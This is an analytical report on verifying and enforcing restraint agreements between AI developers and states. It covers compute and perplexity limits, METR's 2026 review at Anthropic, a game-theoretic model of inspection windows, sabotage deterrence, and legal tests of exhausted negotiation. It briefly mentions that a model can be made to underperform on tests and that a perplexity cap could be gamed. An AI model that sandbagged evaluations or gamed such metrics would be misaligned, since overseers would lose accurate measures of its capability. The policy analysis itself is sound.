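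- *Publishing compute use.* A developer that reported how much computing power it used for training would reveal some of its strategy to rivals. But a false report is cheap unless someone else can check it. Even accurate figures would miss progress made through better algorithms.
- *Delaying a model.* A delay sinks a real cost in lost sales and perhaps a lost lead. A company whose model was not ready, or which was short of chips, could present an unavoidable delay as restraint. Delaying a release also shows less than delaying training, because the company can go on using the finished model internally to build the next one. Anthropic's six-week training delay is therefore better evidence than a late launch would be, but its value depends on what the company would otherwise have done in those weeks.
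- *Signing binding contracts.* A company could agree to forfeit money if it trained a model above some limit. This ties its hands at little cost if it is sincere, but the sum has to be large. A forfeit of $1 billion would be less than 0.1% of what Anthropic was worth after its first day on the stock market. An insincere company would look for vague terms, or sign a contract that it expected a court to strike down under competition law. Chinese and American developers would also need a court or an escrow agent (a third party that holds the money) that both trusted.

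Evaluators inside the company would make both a delay and a contract more convincing, because they could confirm that the model had been ready to train and that the company had not moved the work elsewhere.

### Weakness or marketing?

Rivals may take restraint as a sign of weakness. Jervis notes that when a large power backs down in a way that would seem normal for a small one, others may see an invitation to take advantage. A side that stresses how much it needs cooperation also lets its rival demand more in return for continuing to cooperate. And the other side may really be hostile, as Hitler was when British leaders in the 1930s, anxious to avoid a needless conflict, treated him as a man with limited grievances.

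A developer's offer of restraint is less likely to be mistaken for weakness if the developer makes clear that it can race and will do so if nobody follows, as Harding did before the naval conference of 1921. A pause by the leader is also harder to mistake for weakness than a pause by a company that was already falling behind.

The suspicion that a company's caution is marketing is harder to answer. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers how powerful it is. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on good practices bringing rewards, such as easier recruiting. Those rewards make the practices weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about profit would adopt them too.

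A developer deciding whether to give up months of progress needs to know whether a rival would keep its promise of restraint even at a real loss. It can't learn that from steps that left the rival no worse off. For some other purposes, a company's motive doesn't matter. An evaluator, for example, can report a dangerous incident whether the company let them in out of conscience or for publicity.

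## Can cheating be detected in time and made not to pay?

A developer that sincerely stops may later change its mind and resume in secret. An agreement can hold despite this if the other parties are likely to detect cheating in time to respond, and if their response would leave the cheater no better off than if it had complied. To detect cheating, they first need something they can measure.

### What an agreement could limit

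Chips are the easiest to count, since frontier training needs many thousands of specialised ones and few companies make them. But a cap on chips, like a cap on data centres, would not cover improvements in algorithms.

A limit on training runs would cap the number of calculations used to train a model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger training runs lead to stronger models, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason longer before it answers.

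Test scores more directly measure what people worry about. But a developer can test a model only once it exists, and a developer that wants a low score can make the model underperform. Tests also become less informative as models approach full marks.

The share of AI research done by AI is the quantity closest to the runaway self-improvement that people fear. Amodei called for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement in an essay in early December 2026, but there is no agreed way to measure that share. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

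### A limit on how well models predict text

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, in an enormous collection of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for solving problems, writing working software and behaving well.

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training. Researchers often express it as perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as someone choosing between two equally likely ones.

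In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches roughly 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

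He proposed that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They would then set the next limit. One advantage of the measure is that it works the same way however much of the research AI has done.

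On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included the company's own loss curve, something labs almost never publish. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it ignores everything a model learns in the second stage of training. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic also objects that a limit on loss would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

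Losses are also hard to compare between companies because their models split words into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in eight. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity per token is 8. If the second splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity per token is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic would reach a limit on loss per token first.

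In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project think this problem is solvable, because a third party could test every company's models on a shared set of texts. They worry more about deliberate gaming. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might need to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. Larsen and his colleagues also worry about overhang, meaning improved methods that a company discovers during the limit and saves up. Capability could jump if the limit lapsed or someone stole the methods.

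Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit as a first standard that others could amend, though they prefer other ways of pacing. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss by itself would come too late. Pachocki's proposal also doesn't say who would decide whether a company had broken the limit, and whoever decides would need access to the company's internal information.

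### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 was a trial of that kind of access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were trying to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic provided training metrics, figures for the computing power used in each stage, test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

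Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The rate of improvement on a combined index of test scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

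Access let METR correct the public record. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that in a private version METR read, the company's central estimate was just under double, and it considered more than double plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

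The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the missing material, Anthropic refused to supply it. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) told the committee's chair that the details could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

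Midway through the exercise, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divided its computing power between safety and capability, before METR had reached a conclusion. For anyone designing an agreement, this matters more than the redactions. Several proposals for pacing would limit that same division of computing power, and Anthropic could end any part of the exercise because it had volunteered for it. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of its team during the period, and that the person had declined. An inspector under an agreement would need access that the company could not withdraw and an income that did not depend on being invited back.

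A second difficulty is that METR's estimate is imprecise. If developers agreed to go no faster than 1.5 times their old pace, a measurement that could mean 1.1 or 2.9 couldn't show whether anyone had broken the agreement. METR also published its estimate about a year after the acceleration had begun. A rule that forbids something definite, such as starting a training run above a certain size, would be much easier to enforce than a limit on pace.

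### Inspection between governments

Governments would have more to hide from each other than Anthropic had from METR, so most proposals for verification between states rely on more than one method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including protected whistleblowers. Several weak checks can add up to a stronger one. If three independent methods each have a 30% chance of catching a secret training run, there is a 66% chance that at least one will catch it. But engineers have not yet built some of the devices or tested them against a government trying to fool them.

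In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting work on superintelligence, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, far fewer than frontier models use, and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 high-end chips. It would also prohibit research that makes training much more efficient, because such research would let a cheater do more with the few chips it could hide. Research is much harder to police than hardware, and the treaty would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations of this ban.

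Inspection may also fail because it reveals too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that a country must reveal enough to assure its rival that it is complying, but not so much that the rival can use the information against it. Often no level of openness meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman point out that countries everywhere arm themselves and very rarely agree to limit arms, although both sides could save money by doing so. They found the trade-off between assurance and security in the great-power arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

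Their argument applies well to AI. An inspector who reads a company's training code to check for a secret project also learns how to train a better model. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its redactions, even though it was dealing with an American nonprofit rather than a Chinese ministry. A full list of data centres would also give an attacker a list of targets. Devices that report only whether a chip is within the rules could reduce this problem if both sides trusted them. Counting chips reveals less than reading code, which is another reason to build an agreement around hardware, even though it would miss improvements in algorithms.

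### How long does a halted leader stay ahead?

How quickly an agreement must detect cheating depends on how quickly a cheat could draw ahead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works this out for a leading and a following country. He takes many of his starting figures from the AI Futures Project. The follower begins six months behind and progresses through its own research and through diffusion, or copying what the leader already knows.

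Suppose that the leader halts and the follower doesn't. The follower keeps copying, but more and more slowly, because there is less left to copy. In the simplest version of the model it catches up after

ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is how much of its progress comes from copying relative to its own research when the leader halts. With u at 3.9, copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, and a halted leader stays ahead for twice its original lead, or 12 months instead of six. If copying ended the moment the leader stopped, the lead would last 30 months. It lasts 12 because the follower can go on learning from what the leader has already done.

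A leader that slows down without halting can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In the full model, this takes less than 1% of the leader's computing power, because the follower's own research is weak and cutting research computing to a quarter only halves the pace. But the gap still narrows, so a leader that wants to stop later will have less time before the follower catches up.

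The same model casts doubt on the national rule that the AI Futures Project preferred, a monthly cap on risk. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 80%. A risk cap on the leader alone raises it to 97%, because the cap starts to constrain the leader late, when capability is high, and lets an unrestrained follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. If the leader instead spends 5% of its computing power on capability and 25% on safety throughout, the chance is 41%. A one-year pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, brings it to 29%.

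A two-year pause by both countries reduces the risk of catastrophe to 7%, which is the argument for an agreement. All of these figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, the risk after the same pause is 79%.

### Why an agreement runs out of time

Suppose both countries have agreed to pause for three years, and the follower secretly resumes. The leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, less the time the leader needs to restart. The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips, and a secret project that starts later has more of them to close the same gap. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. Catching up would take 12 months if the project started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months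 if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover the project would be fast enough at the beginning of the pause but too slow a year later.

How much inspection is enough depends on what each country stands to gain. Gan gives each of them these payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cheating that the rival doesn't answer | 3.2 |
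| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Without inspection, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspection catches a cheat in time, the result is a race, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If q is the chance of being caught in time, the expected value of cheating is 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q). Once q reaches about 32%, that is no better than the 2.5 from complying.

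Gan assumes that inspectors make discoveries at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of a discovery within a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m is 0.383/w. At the start, when w is 12, inspectors can take up to about 31 months on average to find a cheat, because about a third of discoveries would still come within the first year. As the window shrinks, m has to rise to keep the chance at 32%.

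Inspection costs each country 27m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an inspection rate m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors can deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of pausing after paying for it |
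|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay them.

Small changes in the terms move the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
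|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

The 31.8-month figure is a limit of the calculation. By then, a cheat would need more time to catch up than is left in the three-year pause, so the leader would restart on schedule before losing its lead.

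All of these dates depend on assumed inputs. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and he also chose the cost of inspection. The dates show the direction of each change's effect and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is firmer, since it requires only that capabilities stay frozen while computing power grows. If the agreement stopped the growth in chips as well as in capability, the window would stay open, much as the naval powers of 1922 capped the ships themselves.

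Changing some of the assumptions could overturn the conclusion. The payoffs treat being overtaken as a strategic defeat. But in Gan's own simulation, the paused leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final level of capability first, even though a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes it during the pause. If only finishing first counts, this kind of cheating gains the follower little. Inspection just good enough to deter a calculating government would also miss cheating by a determined one 68% of the time.

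The payoffs above assume a much safer race than the rest of the model does. When Gan uses the model's own 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that catches a rival cheating at the start would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of inspection deters cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

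### What could make cheating unprofitable

The obvious penalty for cheating is for the cheated country to resume racing, because it can do that without a court or allies. But resuming the race hurts that country and everyone else, and the threat is less believable the more dangerous the race is. The penalty also works only while the cheated country can still catch up, so a long delay in detecting the cheating undermines it.

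Trade and chip controls punish the cheat with less danger to bystanders, but they work as a threat only if the other side has something to lose. A country that already can't buy advanced chips has little to fear from a ban on selling them, so permanent export controls can't also serve as a threat. Chip controls also work slowly, because a cheat can keep using the chips it has. Controls kept in place as a precaution would give the leader in Gan's model a little more time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion, by guarding algorithms better, lengthens it to 14.9. The model doesn't include the drawbacks of either policy, and China would have less reason to sign an agreement if it expected America to tighten controls whatever China did.

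Shared benefits also discourage cheating, by making compliance worth more. A leader that trades technology for restraint, as in *The IAEA Solution*, can withhold the next delivery if it finds cheating, which is a milder and more believable threat than a race. In Gan's example, matched safety research raises the value of a joint pause only from 2.5 to 2.6, but it extends the agreement by more than six months. Cheap medicines or access to AI services would have the same effect if they were worth as much to both countries.

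The follower needs such inducements most when it expects to lose a race. If the leader would win 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from an agreement that preserves this division, and the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 2.9. But selling the follower more chips, or teaching it more about AI, would shorten the time it needed to break out, so a leader would do better to share the products of AI than the means of making it.

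The most drastic proposal is to threaten sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a great power would disrupt a rival's project to build an AI system able to dominate it, covertly at first and by open attack if that failed. If every power expects this, none has much reason to start such a project. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already describes the situation to some extent. Its appeal is that it requires neither a treaty nor trust.

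Critics question the comparison with nuclear weapons. A government can wait for a nuclear attack and then retaliate, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeded. It would therefore need to know how close the project was to success, which is hard to detect. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that the strategy needs clearer and earlier red lines. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, doubted that states could rely on such attacks to work, and worried that they might escalate into war. A developer can also spread its work over many sites or put them underground, and its researchers would still have their knowledge if the buildings were destroyed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that new technology could make any such deterrence temporary.

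The threat of sabotage also makes inspection harder, because governments that expect attacks will hide their data centres, whose locations inspectors need to know. A remote threat may make a secret project look riskier, but a country that carried out sabotage on ambiguous evidence could start the conflict that an agreement was meant to prevent.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A combines several of these measures. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Development continues until 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and the two countries then pause it until 2040. Each country declares its computing power. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and research becomes transparent.

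The parts of the plan support each other. Counting chips makes it harder to build a secret cluster, and auditing the declared clusters makes it harder to hide a forbidden run among permitted ones. Open research covers what hardware checks miss, since a company that has to publish its methods can't easily save up improvements for later. A fixed end date makes waiting more attractive than an indefinite ban would.

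Coe and Vaynman's objection applies most strongly to open research, because the leader would be giving away the methods that keep it ahead. Sharing them would spread safety knowledge, but it would also narrow the gap between the two countries, and in Gan's model closely matched rivals have less time to respond to a breakout.

Five years is also a long time for the checks to keep working, more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's example. The comparison is rough because his countries pause when AI has only just learned to automate software engineering, while Plan A pauses near the top of his scale. At that level, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast, which would probably make a breakout quicker. Cheaper monitoring, a faster response, matched safety research and a cap on new chips would all help. The six years between signing and pausing would at least let inspectors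 practise while a mistake could still be tolerated.

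## How do law and ethics decide that good-faith efforts are exhausted?

Plan A works only if the United States and China reach an agreement. If they don't, somebody will have to judge whether they tried hard enough. Courts, trade panels and labour boards have long made such judgements, because the law sometimes lets a party act alone only after it has tried to agree. Philosophers ask a similar question about going to war. All of them have to judge when efforts are exhausted, meaning that further attempts at agreement are no longer worth the sacrifice or risk. They first have to decide which attempts were in good faith, meaning that the party making them really aimed to succeed and offered terms the other side could accept.

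### What counts as an attempt?

In the mid-1960s West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands tried to divide part of the North Sea bed. They settled the boundaries near the shore. Further out, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted each boundary to run at an equal distance from the nearest coast on either side. But West Germany's coast curves inward, so its two boundaries would have met not far out to sea and left it with a triangle of seabed. West Germany wanted a share in proportion to the length of its coastline. Separate talks with each neighbour failed, and so did three rounds of joint talks in 1966.

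The governments then asked the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, which legal principles applied. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), the judges held that states in such a dispute must make their negotiations "meaningful", which they are not when either side insists on its own position "without contemplating any modification of it". The talks of 1965 and 1966 had failed this test. Denmark and the Netherlands believed that the law required their method, so they saw no reason to consider another, and West Germany could not accept the result. The court rejected both sides' legal theories and expected them to negotiate again. In 1971 the three countries signed treaties that extended West Germany's area to the middle of the North Sea.

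Forty years later the same court had to decide whether a state had tried to negotiate at all. War broke out between Georgia and Russia on the night of 7 August 2008. On 12 August Georgia sued, accusing Russia of ethnic cleansing in two breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. It relied on a treaty against racial discrimination that lets a state sue over a dispute "not settled by negotiation" or by the treaty's own procedures. The court dismissed the case by ten votes to six because Georgia had tried neither negotiation nor those procedures.

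According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 April 2011* (2011), negotiation is more than an exchange of accusations. It requires at least a "genuine attempt" to hold discussions aimed at resolving the dispute. A state that makes this attempt must then show that the talks failed, became futile or reached deadlock. Georgia and Russia had talked for years about the status of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, but those talks did not count because they were not about discrimination, the subject of Georgia's claim. Russia's foreign minister had also said that he did not think Russia would be in the mood even to speak to Georgia's president. This did not help Georgia's case, because Georgia had never proposed talks about discrimination.

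Five of the judges, including the court's president, thought this unrealistic. In their *Joint dissenting opinion*, Owada, Simma and colleagues (2011) argued that the court should have asked whether any reasonable prospect of a settlement remained, and that in the middle of a war there was plainly none. They cited a 1962 case in which Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa over its rule of what is now Namibia. South Africa objected that they had never negotiated with it directly, only through the United Nations. The court replied that the form of the talks mattered less than the attitudes of the two sides, and that neither showed any sign of changing its position.

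The dissenters were probably right about August 2008. But their test would let a state decide that its rival was hopeless without asking it, much as Washington never proposed a ban on hydrogen bomb tests to Moscow. The majority's test requires little more than a sincere proposal and time for a reply, and Georgia could try again after failing it. The Georgian government said the court could still hear the case once formal negotiations had run their course, according to Civil.ge's *Georgia Says ICJ Ruling Leaves Room for Further Legal Actions Against Russia*.

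### Who must be asked, and for how long?

Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets. American shrimp boats have to fit their nets with a device that lets turtles escape, and from May 1996 the United States refused shrimp from any country without much the same rule. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose appeal judges ruled on the ban in *United States* (1998). They accepted the ban's purpose but objected to how the United States had applied it, partly because it had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas and made no serious effort to negotiate one with the four complainants.

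The United States kept the ban but began to negotiate. In October 1998 it sent governments around the Indian Ocean a list of possible terms for a treaty. Conferences in Malaysia and Australia followed, and in July 2000 a meeting of 24 countries adopted a draft agreement. The United States also let countries qualify with a different programme if that programme protected turtles about as well.

Malaysia argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement before imposing a ban. A WTO panel disagreed in 2001. It held that the United States had to take the initiative, negotiate with all the interested parties, and make serious efforts in good faith before enforcing a ban, but did not have to reach an agreement. Because the United States had greater scientific, diplomatic and financial means, the panel expected more from it than from a poorer country. But the panel did not blame the United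 States for the draft's lack of legal force, since other governments had wanted it to be non-binding.

Malaysia appealed and lost. The judges explained in the WTO's *United States* (2001) that a duty to reach agreement would give every negotiating country a veto. The United States owed each group of countries comparable effort, meaning similar resources and energy, even if one negotiation produced a treaty and another did not.

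The United States could therefore keep its ban, but only as long as it continued to make serious efforts to reach an agreement. The panel described the ban as a provisional measure for an emergency and said that the efforts could be reassessed at any time. Steps that showed good faith at the start of a negotiation might not be enough later. Under this standard, a government cannot hold one round of talks, declare them a failure and then do as it likes.

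### When is a deadlock real?

American labour law has the most developed test of when talks are exhausted. An employer that is negotiating with a union may not change pay or working conditions on its own until the two sides reach an impasse. Even then, it may make only changes that its earlier offers reasonably covered.

The leading case began in Kansas City in 1965. Taft Broadcasting, which owned radio and television stations there, wanted to move announcers freely between jobs and record more programmes in advance. The announcers' union resisted because both changes would mean fewer jobs and lower pay. After more than 23 meetings, the two sides had settled several small matters but none of the large ones. In October the union told its members that there was no progress and that the sides were further apart on many points than when they started. By early December it had ordered picket signs.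 On 4 December the company gave the union a list of changes and put them into effect an hour later.

A trial examiner, who heard the evidence first, ruled that there was no impasse, because both sides were still making small moves on recording. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the law, overruled him. The NLRB's *Taft Broadcasting Co* (1967) calls impasse "a matter of judgment" and lists five factors:

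- the history of bargaining between the parties
- their good faith in the negotiations
- how long they have negotiated
- how important the disputed issues are
- what the parties themselves thought at the time about the state of the talks

The board applied these criteria to the situation as the parties saw it on 4 December. It found that both had bargained sincerely, that progress on the critical issues was "imperceptible", and that nothing suggested more meetings would have produced a contract.

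The union went to court and lost again. In *American Federation of Television and Radio Artists v. National Labor Relations Board*, Leventhal (1968) found the case close on the facts. He accepted that some bargaining can continue during a deadlock, and that the question was whether further discussion had any realistic chance of being fruitful "at that time".

The deadlock did not last. After a strike that began in December, the company and the union agreed on a contract by the following July. In *Charles D. Bonanno Linen Service v. NLRB* (1982), the Supreme Court described an impasse as a temporary condition that almost always ends, either because someone changes their mind or because of economic pressure. When it ends, the duty to bargain returns. The board's finding therefore allowed the company to act in December 1965 but did not imply that the deadlock would continue in 1966. The Soviet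 walkout from the missile talks in 1983 could have justified a similar finding, even though a treaty followed four years later.

In *United Packinghouse, Food & Allied Wkrs. Int. U. v. NLRB*, a federal appeals court said that a deadlock in labor negotiations is not valid if one side caused it by failing to bargain in good faith. An employer also can't refuse to bargain just because it is sure the union won't compromise. In a case that reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in 1968, a company had refused to meet a union until it made more "reasonable" demands. The union lowered its demands slightly, and the company refused again. The examiner found that the company had to test its opinion of the union by meeting it. If the company was right, they would reach an impasse and it would be free to stop bargaining.

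### Is a last resort ever reached?

Just war theory, the branch of ethics concerned with when war is permissible, usually requires war to be a last resort. *The Challenge of Peace*, a 1983 letter by the American Catholic bishops, states this condition strictly, saying that a government must first have exhausted all peaceful alternatives.

In his preface to the 1992 edition of *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that we never reach the last option, or never know that we have, because there is always another diplomatic note to send or another meeting to hold. A literal requirement of last resort would therefore forbid every war, including wars of self-defence.

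He was writing about the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations imposed a trade embargo within days. In November the Security Council authorised force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. The American and Iraqi foreign ministers met in Geneva on 9 January but reached no agreement, and the bombing began on 17 January. Critics wanted to give the embargo another year. Nobody could prove that the embargo would have failed, but waiting would have prolonged both the occupation of Kuwait and the embargo's harm to Iraqi civilians.

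The common reply to Walzer is that a government need only try the reasonable options. *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), a report by an international commission that Canada set up, applies this standard to military intervention. It says governments need not have tried every other measure, since there is often no time, but must have reasonable grounds for believing the untried ones would have failed.

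This makes the condition usable but also easier to abuse, because a government that wants a war can call any alternative unreasonable. In March 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector in Iraq, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his remaining work would take months. Letting him finish was a reasonable option by almost any standard, but the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. They never found the stockpiles they had expected.

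### Shared elements and conflicts

The four fields grew up largely apart, but the same elements recur in them:

| Element | Where it mattered |
|---|---|
| A real offer | Georgia accused Russia but never proposed talks about discrimination |
| Willingness to revise it | Denmark and the Netherlands would consider only one way to draw the line |
| Enough time | Taft negotiated for six months, while Georgia sued within days |
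| Contact with the right parties | The United States negotiated with its neighbours but not with Asian exporters |
| A record that others can inspect | The union's own bulletins showed that it saw no progress |
| A finding that can be reversed | A panel could reassess American efforts to protect turtles at any time |

Just war theory is the weakest on the last two. Governments often keep their reasons for going to war secret, and a later finding that they should have waited cannot undo the deaths the war caused.

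The fields differ on how much a party must compromise. Under the North Sea judgment, a party that refuses to consider any change has failed to negotiate. American labour law does not require concessions as part of the duty to bargain, and Taft held firm on its main demand throughout. But Taft did give way on lesser points and at least discussed the larger ones, so the gap between the fields is smaller than it looks. A party can show an open mind without giving up what it most wants, but its openness is harder to believe if it never changes anything.

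These sources also disagree about whether a party must approach a rival who seems certain to refuse. The majority in the Georgian case and the American labour examiner would require it, while the dissenting judges and the Canadian-backed commission would accept good reasons for expecting failure instead. Requiring an approach is usually the better rule when asking takes little effort, because people are often wrong about what their rivals will refuse.

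The fields differ most in what exhaustion permits. For Georgia it would have meant a court hearing, for Taft a new work schedule, for the United States a trade ban, and in ethics it can mean a war. Across the fields, the proof required does not get stricter as the consequences get worse, though one would expect it to. The International Court of Justice demanded formal proof before it would hear a case, whereas governments have started wars on their own assessment that nothing else would work. The WTO panel did tie strictness to consequences when it said that import bans, as an especially heavy weapon, need tighter rules than milder measures.

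### What does not carry over to AI

Each of the three legal tests relies on a neutral body to apply it, and even these bodies can disagree, as when the labour examiner and the board drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Rival AI developers have no such body. American companies share a court system, but the courts are more likely to punish them for agreeing to slow down than for failing to try. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Each side would therefore judge its own efforts, and a side that wanted to race would be tempted to conclude that it had done enough.

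Delay is also more dangerous in an AI race than in most of these cases. The seabed did not change while three governments argued over it, and Taft's announcers kept working under the old contract. AI developers can keep raising capability while they talk. A long negotiation may therefore use up the time in which an agreement would have helped, and an insincere party may negotiate only to gain that time. But the risk of delay is a poor reason to give up early if the alternative to talking is an even faster race. The last-resort rule in ethics postpones a dangerous act until other options have failed, and in AI the dangerous act is already under way.

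The turtles were in a similar position, since they kept drowning while governments negotiated. The WTO allowed the American import ban in the meantime, on condition that the talks continued. That ruling would not excuse racing during talks on AI, because the ban was meant to protect the turtles, while racing would add to the danger that the talks were meant to reduce.

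## What evidence would show that restraint between AI developers had failed?

Suppose that in 2028 a leading developer announces that it offered to slow down, that its rivals would not agree, and that it will now go as fast as it can. No court or labour board has the authority to test that claim, so governments, investors and the public would have to weigh the evidence themselves. They would first need to know what the developer meant, because "restraint failed" can describe four different findings:

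| Finding | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made a serious attempt | No offer with definite terms reached anyone able to accept it | A dated text that the rival received and answered |
| A rival refused one offer | The text, the reply and the time the rival had to consider it | A counter-offer, which means that bargaining has begun |
| A party broke an agreement | Independent checks that show forbidden conduct, and no good explanation for it | Unclear wording, or an honest mistake that the party quickly corrected |
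| No acceptable agreement exists | Varied offers that all fail, and a known obstacle that explains why | A narrower deal that both sides would take |

Examples of the four, in order, are the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb, the French physicists' reply to Szilard, the Soviet germ weapons programme and, probably, Stalin's position in 1946.

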